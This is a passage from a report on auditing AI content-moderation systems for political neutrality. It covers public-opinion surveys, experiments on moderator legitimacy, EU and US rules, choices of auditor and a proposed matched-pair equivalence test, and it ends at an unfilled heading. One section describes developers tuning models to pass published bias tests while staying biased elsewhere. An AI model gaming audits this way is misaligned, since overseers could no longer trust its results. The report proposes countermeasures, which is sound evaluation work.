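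It also doesn't cover whose views the sites censor. A separate question about major technology companies in general gives some idea. In 2024, 71% of Republicans said these companies favour liberals over conservatives, up from 64% in 2018. Half of Democrats said the companies treat both sides equally, while 25% said they favour conservatives and 22% said they favour liberals.

The wording also makes the question a weak measure of perceived neutrality, because someone who believes that platforms delete neo-Nazi posts, and approves of it, could truthfully answer "very likely". The 83% therefore includes both people who see a partisan double standard and people who merely think that platforms have rules about extreme views. Neither group's answers are evidence of how platforms behave.

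These figures also predate Meta's loosening of its rules in January 2025 and its move to AI review. *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much* (St. Aubin, 2026) reports that 69% of adults in June 2026 said social media companies have too much power and influence in politics, down from 78% in February 2024. This suggests that general suspicion has eased a little, but a person can think a company too powerful without thinking it biased. *How Americans think about censorship of news in the U.S.* (2026) reports that substantial shares of adults in the same 2026 survey thought social media companies intentionally keep news from the public. That question is about news, not users' political opinions, so it can't extend the series in the table.

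The parties have moved closer on what platforms owe their users. Goldberg (2026), in *Free Speech Online*, compares YouGov surveys from 2022 and 2025:

| Share who agree | Republicans 2022 | Republicans 2025 | Democrats 2022 | Democrats 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online speech should be uncensored | 67% | 57% | 31% | 41% |
| Free speech does not oblige platforms to amplify everyone's views | 49% | 60% | 73% | 72% |

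On the first statement, the gap between the parties shrank from 36 points to 16. That is still large enough for a single set of rules to look too strict to many Republicans and too lax to many Democrats.

In a January 2025 YouGov poll, 45% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats called political bias among fact-checkers a very serious problem. Replacing fact-checkers with AI may not reassure them. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,036 adults in July and August 2026 about which signs make information seem factual. Verification by an AI bot appears to have been the least convincing sign listed, with only about one in ten adults very likely to rely on it.

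### Who people accept as a moderator

Experiments can separate the effect of the moderator from the effect of the decision. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users four moderation decisions each. The researchers picked real posts that people disagreed about removing. They randomly varied whether each post stayed up and whether participants were told the decision came from a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users.

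Participants rated each decision on five statements: they were satisfied with the decision, the moderator can be trusted, it can be fair and impartial, Facebook should keep using it, and it should have the authority to decide. The researchers summed the ratings into a score for perceived legitimacy, or how far people accept the moderator's right to decide. Possible scores span 20 points.

The expert panel's decisions scored 1.8 points higher than the algorithm's and 1.7 points higher than the jury's. The sample was too small to rank the other three moderators or to determine the effect of party. Independents gave the lowest scores, but no difference between any two political groups was statistically significant.

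At the end, participants compared the four moderators directly. About half (51%) called the algorithm the most impartial, far more than chose any other. Yet only 30% called it the most trustworthy, and 34% called it the least trustworthy. Its supporters said it has no beliefs or agenda, and its critics said it can't follow nuance and context. An auditor who proves that a system is impartial may therefore confirm what many people already believe without addressing their real worry, which is that it misreads posts.

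In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) report a much larger experiment from summer 2023. They asked 3,000 Americans to rate possible juries for deciding which posts deserve the label "harmfully misleading". They told participants to imagine disagreeing with the jury's decision, because people rarely question a moderator who agrees with them. Each rating averages responses, on a scale from 1 to 7, to nearly the same five statements.

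| Who decides | Perceived legitimacy |
|---|---|
| Experts on the subject | 4.2 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.1 |
| Journalists | 3.7 |
| Three laypeople from a politically balanced jury | 3.6 |
| Three laypeople from a nationally representative pool | 3.4 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.2 |
| Computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| Head of the company | 2.8 |
| Coin flip | 2.8 |

The algorithm scored only about 0.2 points more than a coin flip. A coin flip perfectly meets two of the standards of neutrality, equal flag rates and equal error rates, but people still rejected it, presumably because it is useless for moderation. People are therefore unlikely to accept a moderator on evidence of equal treatment unless there is also evidence that it is accurate.

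Lay juries gained legitimacy when they had 30 members instead of three, when members had to pass a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and when they could discuss the content. With all three features, representative and balanced juries both scored 4.2 for legitimacy, the same as the subject experts. Expanding a jury from 30 people to 3,000 did not make it more legitimate.

The parties differed mainly over experts. Republicans rated them lower than Democrats did, though they still preferred experts to a basic lay jury. Republicans rated the best lay juries above the best expert panels, while Democrats did the reverse. Martel and colleagues note that Republicans also wanted lay jurors to pass the knowledge test, and suggest that Republicans object more to who the experts are than to expertise itself. Ratings of the algorithm, the coin and the company head, taken together, were similar across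 parties, so in 2023 there was no sign that one party liked automated moderation much more than the other did.

### When people don't mind an automated moderator

A third experiment found that ratings of fairness, trust and legitimacy did not differ significantly between human and algorithmic moderation. In *Common sense or censorship*, Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021) showed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal a post containing either profanity or hate speech, followed by a notice that a moderator had removed it. The moderator was either a man with a common local name or an algorithm called ModerHate. When the notice gave no reason for the removal, people rated the algorithm as slightly more transparent than the man.

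The two studies may have reached different results because they asked about different kinds of decisions. Gonçalves and colleagues chose posts that were plainly hateful or profane, so most participants saw a machine get an easy case right. Martel and colleagues asked people to imagine a decision they thought was wrong, and earlier research suggests that people judge algorithms more harshly than humans for mistakes. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies also differed in their countries, their dates, and whether each participant rated several moderators.

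In *Shall AI moderators be made visible?*, Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022) had participants spend two days on a simulated social network, where some of the moderated comments were clearly harsh and others ambiguous. Participants trusted the decisions less, and saw the system as less accountable, when the moderator was an AI than when it was other users. The ambiguous comments are more like the political posts that cause disputes, so people seem likely to react similarly when an AI moderates political arguments, though the evidence is thin.

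Pan, Gonçalves and Martel all asked participants to judge a generic algorithm, not a language model that reads a written policy and gives reasons for its verdict. People might think such a model understands context better, or they might find it more opinionated. Martel and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who discussed a conspiracy theory with GPT-4 trusted AI much more afterward. Similarly, a moderator that explains its decisions fluently might gain trust whether or not those decisions are fair.

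### Agreement matters more than procedure

In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, the best predictor of legitimacy was whether people agreed with the decision. Moving from strong disagreement to strong agreement raised the score by about 7.4 points, four times the gap between the expert panel and the algorithm. Many participants explained their ratings of a moderator simply by saying what they thought of the post.

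Democrats and Republicans want different outcomes from moderation. In late 2021, Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, gave 2,564 Americans 16 hypothetical cases each about whether to remove a post. Overall, participants chose to remove 71% of posts denying the Holocaust, 69% of those denying the 2020 election result, 66% of those against vaccines and 58% of those denying climate change. Democrats chose to remove most posts on every topic. Republicans mostly left climate denial up and were almost evenly split on the other three topics.

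When asked to choose, 64% of Republicans put freedom of expression ahead of stopping disinformation, while 66% of Democrats chose the opposite. Republicans and Democrats also differed on removals, even among people who held accurate beliefs about the topic. Severe consequences, such as deaths, raised the chance of removal by 9 percentage points. The account holder's party had little effect, and neither Republicans nor Democrats were harder on accounts from the other party.

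The two experiments suggest that a perfectly neutral moderator could still be trusted less by one party's supporters than by the other's. If its decisions were, on average, one step further from Republicans' wishes than from Democrats' on the five-step scale of agreement, Pan and colleagues' estimates would imply a legitimacy gap of about 1.9 points, as large as the gap between experts and an algorithm. Low trust among one party's supporters is therefore a reason to test a system, but doesn't by itself show that the system is biased. A platform could also raise users' average trust by deciding cases the way most of them like, without becoming any fairer to the rest.

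### Would publishing an audit change trust?

None of these experiments showed people an audit. The closest evidence is about explanations for removing content, and it is discouraging. Gonçalves and colleagues showed each person a removal notice that gave no reason, a link to the platform's guidelines, or the specific reason. The specific reason made moderation seem more transparent but no fairer. When the moderator was an algorithm, the link lowered trust by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale and made the outcome seem less fair. Linking to a long technical audit report could have a similar effect.

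Some of the people who trusted the algorithm most in Pan and colleagues' experiment supported it only if it was built fairly, checked by outsiders or subject to appeal to a human. Unlike a link to the rules, an audit could show that those conditions hold. Whether people would believe the audit may depend on who carried it out, because the parties rate experts so differently.

### A trust study an auditor could run

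An auditor can test this directly with a survey experiment. Participants first say whether they would remove or leave up each of several borderline posts, which tells the auditor what decisions each of them would dislike. The auditor then randomly assigns them, separately within each party, to read one of three texts of equal length:

- a neutral description of the platform's moderation, with no mention of an audit
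- the same description with the results of an audit that the system passed
- the same description with an audit that the system failed, the repair that followed and the results of a second test

The auditor must tell readers which side the system treated worse in the failed audit, and should choose that side at random. Republicans who read that the system was biased against Republicans may feel vindicated, while those who read that it was biased against Democrats may be surprised. Averaging the results over both versions keeps either reaction from being mistaken for a general effect of repair.

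After reading, participants answer questions on perceived fairness. The five statements that Pan and colleagues used are a good starting point, but they mix fairness with trust and satisfaction, so the auditor should also report the fairness item alone. Each participant then sees a decision that goes against their earlier choice and says whether they accept it. Because Republicans tend to want fewer removals, the decisions they disagree with will more often be removals, while Democrats will more often disagree with decisions to leave posts up. The auditor should show both kinds of decision equally often within each party, or it will be impossible to separate the effect of party from the effect of decision type.

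The last measure is willingness to appeal, ideally tested with a real appeal form. Half the decisions should be correct under the written rules and half mistaken. A passed audit saves time if it makes people less willing to appeal correct decisions, but if it also stops them from appealing mistakes, it weakens one of the platform's ways of finding errors.

Three texts can't fully show whether people's trust depends on the evidence. If trust rises equally after the passed audit and the repaired failure, people may be giving sensible credit for the repair, or any official-looking report may reassure them. A fourth text, describing a failed audit with no repair, would distinguish these explanations. Trust should fall if people are responding to the evidence, but rise if any official-looking report reassures them.

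The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. The usual formula for comparing two groups is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / d²

Here d is the difference measured in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.842 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power). A d of 0.2 is a reasonable target because it is about the size of the drop in trust that Gonçalves and colleagues found after a link to the guidelines.

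| Aim | People per text in each party | Total, three texts and two parties |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a difference of 0.2 between two texts | 393 | about 2,360 |
| The same, corrected for three comparisons in each party | 524 | about 3,140 |
| The same, corrected for all six comparisons | 606 | about 3,640 |
| Detect a difference of 0.2 between the parties in a text's effect, without correction | 785 | about 4,710 |

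The last row matters if the auditor wants to claim that an audit persuades one party more than the other. A significant effect among Democrats and a nonsignificant one among Republicans don't establish this, because the two effects may be nearly the same size. Adding the fourth text at the basic sample size would take another 786 people. The auditor should name one main outcome in advance, since testing all three outcomes would require further correction.

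The auditor also has to decide whether to name a real platform. An invented one avoids misleading people about a company they use, but it removes the suspicion many Republicans already have of real platforms, which is part of what the study needs to measure. Telling people that a real platform passed an audit it never took could leave some of them believing it even after a correction. The cleaner option is to show participants the results of the real audit once it is finished, but then the study can't randomly assign participants to see a pass or a failure for the same system.

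## Past audits, legal duties and the dispute over who should judge

No published audit seems to have compared a large platform's moderation errors on each political side. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a review of alleged anti-conservative bias, and the EU requires yearly audits of the biggest platforms. Both are easily mistaken for an audit that makes this comparison.

### Facebook asks conservatives what is wrong

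Facebook hired Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator, and the law firm Covington & Burling to look into complaints that it was biased against conservatives. *Covington Interim Report* (Kyl, 2019) describes interviews with about 133 conservative organisations, individuals and lawmakers. The team gave more weight to complaints that came with documented examples or matched what other people had said. The complaints concerned the ranking of posts, the content and advertising rules, the enforcement of both sets of rules, and the political views of Facebook's workforce.

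Some interviewees cited mistaken removals of passages from the Bible, the Declaration of Independence and St Augustine. Many also believed that Facebook acted against conservative content more often than liberal content, but Kyl's team did not test this. It did not sample posts, count errors or interview a comparison group of liberals. Kyl told The Daily Signal that colleagues had spent several days thinking of conservatives who would probably have an opinion on the subject. That is a reasonable way to collect complaints, but the interviews would have produced the same report even if Facebook had been wrongly removing just as many liberal posts.

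The audit drew criticism from both sides. The Republican senator Josh Hawley called it "a smokescreen disguised as a solution" in *Senator Josh Hawley Statement on Facebook's Conservative Bias Audit* (2019). He wanted a trusted third party to examine Facebook's algorithm, key documents and moderation protocols, with the results made public. From the left, Mother Jones complained in *Conservative Report on Facebook Provides No Information at All* (2019) that Kyl hadn't looked for bias. MediaJustice objected in *Facebook Report on Anti-Conservative Bias Promotes False Narrative* that Facebook had launched the review while a separate civil rights audit was examining hate speech and harassment of communities of colour.

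The interviews found one problem that a count of errors would have missed, because reviewers were applying the rule correctly. Facebook's rule against shocking advertisements covered pictures of medical tubes connected to a human body, so the company rejected anti-abortion advertisements about babies who had survived premature birth. Facebook narrowed its enforcement to images of visible pain, distress, blood or bruising. Interviewing people on both sides can therefore help find rules that affect one side more than the other.

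### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Four of these duties are relevant to political neutrality.

| Duty | What a very large platform must do | Does it require a comparison of political sides? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on automation | Publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation, broken down by official EU language | No |
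| Risk assessment | Assess at least once a year the risks its service poses to free expression, non-discrimination, public debate and elections, including risks from its moderation systems | Not explicitly |
| Independent audit | Pay an outside auditor to check its compliance at least once a year | No |
| Data access | Give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks in the EU | No, but researchers could make one |

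The breakdown by language shows that lawmakers saw how an average can hide unequal treatment, but they didn't ask for the same breakdown by political side. An auditor could therefore confirm that a platform had correctly reported a false positive rate of 5%, even if the rate was 2% for one party's supporters and 8% for another's.

The risk assessment offers a better legal basis for a political test. It must cover the right to non-discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination based on political opinion. The Act also requires platforms to apply their own rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner". A platform could reasonably conclude that it has to check whether its moderation model treats parties alike. It could also discuss the risk in a few paragraphs without measuring anything, because the Act prescribes no method.

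Auditors give an opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative on each of the platform's legal duties. Platforms published the first reports in late 2024. Their conclusions follow the Act's articles, none of which calls for error rates by political side. A clean report is therefore good evidence that a platform has an appeals system and publishes what it should, but hardly any evidence about partisan asymmetry in its moderation.

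In December 2025, the European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, for misleading verification badges, a deficient advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to public data. The decision made no finding on whether X's moderation favoured a political side, though the obstacles to data access make that harder to investigate.

Since late October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to request data that platforms don't publish. They apply through a national regulator and must show that they are independent of commercial interests. The research has to concern risks in the EU, so a study of Republicans and Democrats alone would be hard to justify. Privacy is another obstacle. EU law gives special protection to data about people's political opinions, which a researcher would have to infer to calculate error rates by party.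 Matched pairs avoid this problem because they require no information about real users.

### American rules on what chatbots say

In the United States, the federal measures that mention ideological bias in AI deal with the output that models generate for users. They don't regulate how platforms moderate posts.

President Trump's executive order of July 2025, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, covers language models that the government buys. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) turned the order into instructions for federal agencies. Models must be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The rules cover any language model an agency buys, however the agency uses it, so they would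 apply to one that screens comments on the agency's own website. The guidance expressly leaves out regulation of AI used outside the government, so the rules don't apply to the models that Meta or X uses on its own platform.

The guidance requires only modest evidence. Every vendor has to supply an acceptable-use policy, a model, system or data card, materials for users and a way to report biased output. An agency may also request the results of bias tests, such as tests with pairs of political prompts, if it thinks the planned use calls for them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and in May the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) passed the requirements on to the department's buyers. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

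Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, welcomes the memo's aim but objects that vendors evaluate themselves. Earlier guidance on buying AI called for independent evaluation, but the memo doesn't repeat that requirement for language models. Agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most major developers already had contracts. Complaints about biased answers go to the vendor, which decides whether to act on them.

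The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has proposed a policy that would apply beyond government purchases. Under its draft policy statement, a company that distorts its AI's output for undisclosed ideological ends could be deceiving consumers (FTC, 2026). The FTC asked for comments on the draft in July 2026, with a deadline of 31 July. The draft follows from another executive order, issued in December 2025. According to *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), an analysis by the law firm BCLP, the draft stresses disclosure instead of banning such steering outright, and policy statements are normally the least binding guidance an agency issues.

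Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, points out that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and contrasts them with the Oversight Board's measurements of how often chatbots refuse to criticise repressive governments. Neither the draft nor those measurements concern the removal of users' posts. The FTC had opened a separate inquiry into "tech censorship" by platforms, to which the scholars in Jackson's collection were responding. An auditor would be wrong to treat chatbot answers and the moderation of posts as one subject, because a company could disclose every political instruction it gives its chatbot and still run a lopsided moderation system.

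### Moody v. NetChoice and the right to edit

The leading American case on moderation itself is Moody v. NetChoice, which the Supreme Court decided in 2024. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large platforms could moderate, and the Texas law barred them from removing posts because of the viewpoint expressed. The Court returned both cases to the lower courts because they had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that when a platform selects and arranges other people's posts in its main feed, it is expressing itself, and the First Amendment protects that expression. It added that striking the right balance among private speakers is "no job for government".

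The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so it gives users no right to neutral treatment by a platform. After Moody, a state would struggle to create such a right for a platform's main feed. A legal duty to pass a neutrality test would look much like the Texas law. A duty to publish test results would interfere less with editorial choices, but it might also be unconstitutional. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

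Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a further problem with language models in a separate opinion in Moody. If a platform's owners simply tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a language model decides what counts as hateful, a human being may not have made the expressive choice that the Constitution protects. The Court has not settled this question. On Barrett's reasoning, a platform that writes a detailed policy prompt would probably have a stronger claim to protection than one that leaves the meaning of "hateful" to the model. A detailed prompt would also make the platform easier to audit, because auditors could compare its decisions with a written rule.

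### What the Oversight Board and campaigners want

Facebook created the Oversight Board partly in response to the conservatives' complaints, and told Kyl that the Board would represent a range of intellectual viewpoints and act as an outside check on bias within the company. The Board's work now includes language models, and its *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* warns that algorithms can "lean to one side of ideological divides".

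Meta announced its move to AI review in March 2026. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and two other leaders of the Board responded by calling for regular audits of actual performance, publication of Meta's test results and independent oversight. They offered the Board's services as an assessor. They also expected benefits from the move, including fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in languages that platforms have neglected.

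On 1 October the Oversight Board opened a consultation, announced in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It plans to advise the whole industry on using language models in ways that respect free expression, reduce harm and meet human rights standards. Political even-handedness fits within that remit, but the stated purpose doesn't mention it specifically.

In one response, CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, asks whether language models will moderate accounts consistently regardless of follower count, which matters for politicians and party media. It also gives examples of coded hate, such as a juice-box emoji used to refer to Jews. Political groups have their own codes too, and a matched-pair test built from plain insults would miss this kind of abuse.

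Digital-rights groups want more openness from companies but distrust the government as a judge. Writing for EFF, York and McSherry (2026) argue in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that accountability must keep pace with automation. EFF also helped to write the Santa Clara Principles, under which companies should disclose how accurate their automated moderation is and how this varies between languages and content types. Wisniak's organisation wants language models to support human moderators rather than replace them. But when the FTC proposed to judge AI for ideological distortion, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) asked it to withdraw the plan.

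### The case for outside audits

The argument for outside audits is that a small bias can affect many posts, but only someone who sees a large sample of decisions from both sides can detect it. Suppose supporters of each party publish 10 million permitted posts a day, and a platform wrongly flags 0.3% of Party A's and 0.2% of Party B's. Party A's supporters then get 10,000 more wrongful flags every day. Yet someone who posts once a day would be wrongly flagged about every 333 days on side A and every 500 days on side B, and neither user could detect the difference from their own posts.

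A large group of human reviewers can make unequal decisions too, but they differ from one another, so some of their leanings may cancel out. A single model making the decisions can repeat the same mistake across the platform until somebody changes the model or its instructions. Users also can't see the policy prompt, the threshold or what happened to comparable posts by their opponents.

In the University of Queensland's statement on their persona experiments, Civelli and colleagues similarly considered it crucial for "neutral arbiters" to oversee high-stakes moderation. Gianluca Demartini, who led the team, warned that billions of users could be treated unfairly. The biases they induced with personas are a good reason to check working systems, but the statement doesn't say who would qualify as a neutral arbiter.

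### Four objections and how far the replies go

Critics can answer that nobody qualifies, because if full neutrality is impossible for a model, as Fisher and colleagues argue, it is presumably impossible for an auditor too. But the auditor's politics mostly affect the choice of test posts, rule and labels. Once the auditor has fixed those, opponents can recount the results and should get the same numbers. People from opposing sides can make the choices together. If they can't agree, the auditor can publish results under both sides' choices.

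The objection about political pressure is harder to dismiss. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF note that the 2025 order on government purchases names ideas the administration dislikes, including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". They ask readers to imagine an agency that finds newspapers ideologically slanted and makes them change their editorial practices or carry a warning label. A later administration could use the same power over statements about climate or vaccines. Free Press' *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* also objects that the FTC would become "judge and jury" over AI content.

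Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found no meaningful shift to the right since earlier tests among mainstream chatbots except Grok. This is some evidence that government pressure had not yet changed much. Grok's shift could have happened without such pressure, since its owner, Elon Musk, had publicly promised to "fix" an answer and released a new version the next day. But political quizzes are a poor guide to moderation, and a company could loosen its moderation to please a government without altering its chatbot.

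A better reply is to separate the power to define neutrality from the power to punish. A government could guarantee researchers' access to data and penalise false reporting, while letting others choose the standard of neutrality. The three groups themselves suggest that transparency and disclosure measures are more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than the FTC's plan. Separating the powers would reduce the danger but not remove it, because a hostile official could still use a published gap of two percentage points to threaten a company, even if the gap lies within the margin of error.

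The third objection is that platforms may lawfully take a side. A forum for socialists or evangelical Christians doesn't owe its opponents equal treatment, and Moody also protects a large platform's editorial choices. This rules out a general legal duty of neutrality in the United States, but not audits. A platform that favours one side can say so and skip the test. Meta says the same rules apply to everyone, and an auditor can check that claim without disputing the company's right to adopt different rules. Even the groups that oppose the FTC's draft accept that the agency may act against specific false statements that cause commercial harm, though a promise as broad as Meta's might be too vague to qualify.

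Finally, companies can prepare for a published test. Hickok warns that developers can optimise their models for popular benchmarks while problems persist in real use, and Brookings says the same uncertainty applies to the political tests that OpenAI and Anthropic designed for themselves. The choice of test can also make a large difference, whether or not anyone was trying to game it. Grok moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test but still came out as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz.

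Preparing for an audit is harmless if the company trains its AI moderator to treat any two parties alike in any kind of sentence, which is what the audit is meant to encourage. But a moderator that learns only the published sentences may pass the audit and still be biased on others. To prevent this, an auditor can publish the method and a few examples in advance, keep the actual test posts secret until afterwards, and write new ones for the next round. Because outsiders can't check secret posts before the test, people from both political sides should see them in confidence.

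### Company, state, academic or cross-party

The choice of auditor involves trade-offs between independence, access and incentives.

| Auditor | Independence | Access | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Low | Complete, including live settings and appeals | Find faults before the public does, but publish the flattering results |
| Firm paid by the company | Partial | Wide where the law guarantees it | Protect its reputation, but keep the client |
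| Government agency | Independent of the company, but not of politics | Can compel disclosure within constitutional limits | Serve the public, but perhaps also the party in power |
| Academic team | Usually high, unless the company funds it | Often poor without legal rights | Build a reputation for accuracy, but prefer striking findings |
| Cross-party panel | Each side checks the other | None of its own | Catch the other side's tricks, but seek a useful grievance |

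Company staff are best placed to find and fix a fault because they can run thousands of matched pairs through the real system before each update, which no outsider can match. Their results are weak evidence for the public, because the company can choose which standard to report. Kyl's review shows that hiring an outsider isn't enough. Kyl reports that he had complete freedom to choose interviewees and reach conclusions, but he collected opinions and did not measure bias.

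The EU tries to limit the conflict of interest in paid audits. An auditor can't have sold the platform certain other services in the previous year, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform still selects and pays the auditor. Accountants and consultants are also better equipped to check procedures than to decide whether "run them out of town" is a threat.

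A government agency can demand data that a company would never volunteer, but it answers to politicians who benefit from some findings more than others. This conflict of interest is worst shortly before an election, when a moderation audit would attract the most attention.

Academics have produced nearly all the useful measurements so far, mostly from outside the platforms. They are limited by poor access to platform data, as the fine against X illustrates, and the EU's new data rules will help only if platforms comply with them. Many conservatives also distrust academics, and the lower ratings that Republicans gave to experts in the experiment by Martel and colleagues suggest that having academics do the judging won't by itself settle the dispute.

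The Oversight Board doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. According to its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Board's 20 members have varied political backgrounds and can make binding decisions on individual posts. Meta must respond to the Board's wider recommendations but need not follow them. Meta pays for the Board through a trust and controls access to the systems the Board would be assessing. To audit Meta, the Board would need a guaranteed right to data and the freedom to publish a result the company disliked.

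A cross-party panel is the most promising choice for the contested decisions, such as which posts count as equivalent and which ones break the rule, but it is poorly suited to running the software or calculating error rates. The most credible arrangement would therefore have the panel approve the posts and the standard, academics run the test and publish the results, and the platform provide the same system that its users face. Where the law allows, a regulator would guarantee access but have no say in the verdict.

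Even this arrangement favours the parties with seats on the panel. Two large parties may agree that a rule is fair because it mainly affects a small rival or a protest movement tied to neither of them. In countries with many parties, giving each party the same number of seats would give tiny groups great influence, while allocating seats by vote share would let the largest parties outvote the rest. Smaller groups should at least be able to submit test posts, and the panel should publish its reasons when it rejects one.

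## How to run a rigorous audit

A full audit would follow a platform's decisions from the written rule to the outcome of an appeal. No one seems to have published one, so what follows is a proposal. It combines the evidence on moderation with methods that medicine and other fields use to show that two things are nearly the same.

Plaza is an imaginary social network in a country where Parties A and B win most of the votes. Its rules allow insults against political groups but forbid threats and calls to drive people from their homes. A classifier scores every post, a language model with a policy prompt reviews the doubtful ones, human reviewers handle those that are still unclear, and users can appeal. A panel with members from both parties approves the test posts and the standard of neutrality. Plaza gives access to the academics who run the audit.

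### Fix the rule, the standard and the margin

Plaza first hands over its written rules, the exact policy prompt and the score thresholds at which it acts. The panel then decides how the rules apply to doubtful cases, such as whether "Run them out of the town hall" is a threat or a call to vote, and keeps that interpretation fixed until the audit is over.

The panel chooses two standards. The system should make the same decision on both posts in each matched pair, and it should wrongly remove similar shares of the permitted posts that criticise each party. The panel rejects equal flag rates as a standard because one party may receive more threats than the other.

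Each standard needs an equivalence margin, the largest difference that the audit will accept as negligible. For matched pairs, the panel picks 2 percentage points, so the system may flag at most two more of every 100 attacks on one party than of the same attacks on the other. No statistical method can determine whether 2 is the right number. Lakens (2017) suggests in *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, that researchers with no better basis should use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. That would be a bad rule for an audit, because a company could get a looser margin by paying for a smaller test.

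A margin of 2 points would also be far too loose for real posts, where wrongful removals are rare. If Plaza wrongly removes 0.6% of permitted posts criticising A and 0.3% of those criticising B, the gap is 0.3 points, but it wrongly removes posts criticising A twice as often. The panel therefore requires the ratio of the two rates to lie between 0.8 and 1.25. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) tests insurance prices with the same band, which is based on a common American test for discrimination.

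Before sending any test posts, the auditors publicly register all of this, along with the main measures, the sample sizes and the rules for excluding data. The registration should also name the statistical formulas, because an auditor who could choose between them after seeing the data could sometimes determine the verdict. When Huang and Hooker checked 34 Illinois car insurers for pricing factors that stood in for race, the usual formula flagged none of them. A corrected one found a statistically significant effect at all 34, and at 16 the effect was also large enough to matter. For matched pairs, *Tests for equivalence or non-inferiority for paired binary data* compares two equivalence tests and finds that one keeps false passes closer to the intended rate.

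### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

Suppose the auditors run only 200 matched pairs. Plaza's system flags only the attack on A in 13 pairs and only the attack on B in 7. The difference of 3 percentage points is not statistically significant (p = 0.26), so Plaza could truthfully announce that the audit had found no significant bias. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.4 to 7.4 points, so the system might well flag seven more of every 100 attacks on A than on B. With fewer pairs, a statistically significant difference would have been even less likely.

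Researchers often mistake a nonsignificant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and nearly all of the articles that concluded there was no effect based that conclusion on a nonsignificant result.

A very large test can produce a statistically significant difference that is too small to matter. If 10,000 of 100,000 pairs receive different decisions, and those split 5,200 to 4,800, the difference is highly significant but only 0.4 percentage points, well inside the margin.

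Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The auditors start by assuming that the two flag rates differ by at least 2 points, and Plaza passes only if the data rule that out. They calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check whether all of it lies between −2 and 2 points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method runs two tests, one against each end of the margin, both at the 5% level.

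Huang and Hooker's protocol has three possible verdicts, and Plaza's audit can adopt them:

- Pass: the whole interval lies inside the margin.
- Fail: the whole interval lies outside it.
- Insufficient information: the interval crosses the edge of the margin, so the auditors need more data.

The 200 pairs would get the third verdict.

A public "fail" is a serious accusation, so it needs stronger evidence than an internal warning. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) develops separate tests for the two purposes. The first kind mainly guards against declaring a violation that isn't there, while the second mainly guards against missing a real one. Plaza's own staff could use the second kind for routine checks.

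The auditors should also publish the tightest margin the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in a study of what models can report about their own computation. If the interval runs from −0.5 to 1.7 points, Plaza passes at 2 and would have passed at any margin above 1.7. Readers who think 2 points is too generous can check the result against their own limit.

### Build the pairs, then test the test

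Half of the templates contain permitted criticism, such as "[Party]'s councillors lied about the budget and should resign." The other half break the rules, such as "[Party]'s voters have until Sunday to leave town, then we come round." Members of both parties confirm that the two versions of each template deserve the same decision.

Auditors judge wrongful flags and missed violations separately because the two kinds of error can cancel out. A system might wrongly flag criticism of one political side more often than criticism of the other, but also miss more of the threats against that side, so the overall flag rates could be identical.

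The auditors also need to know that their test works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses two checks that would suit this audit well. The null test measures noise by putting every question to an unchanged model twice. In the positive control, the researcher changes the model on purpose to see whether the test detects the change. Plaza could supply a copy of its system with an extra line in the policy prompt, such as "Be especially alert to hostility towards Party A." If the audit can't detect this planted bias, a pass is only weak evidence that the real system is neutral.

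Kaplan also found that readings from an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Some of that variation was probably chance, but it is larger than Plaza's margin. The auditors should therefore send both versions of a pair to the same server, close together in time and in random order.

### How many pairs?

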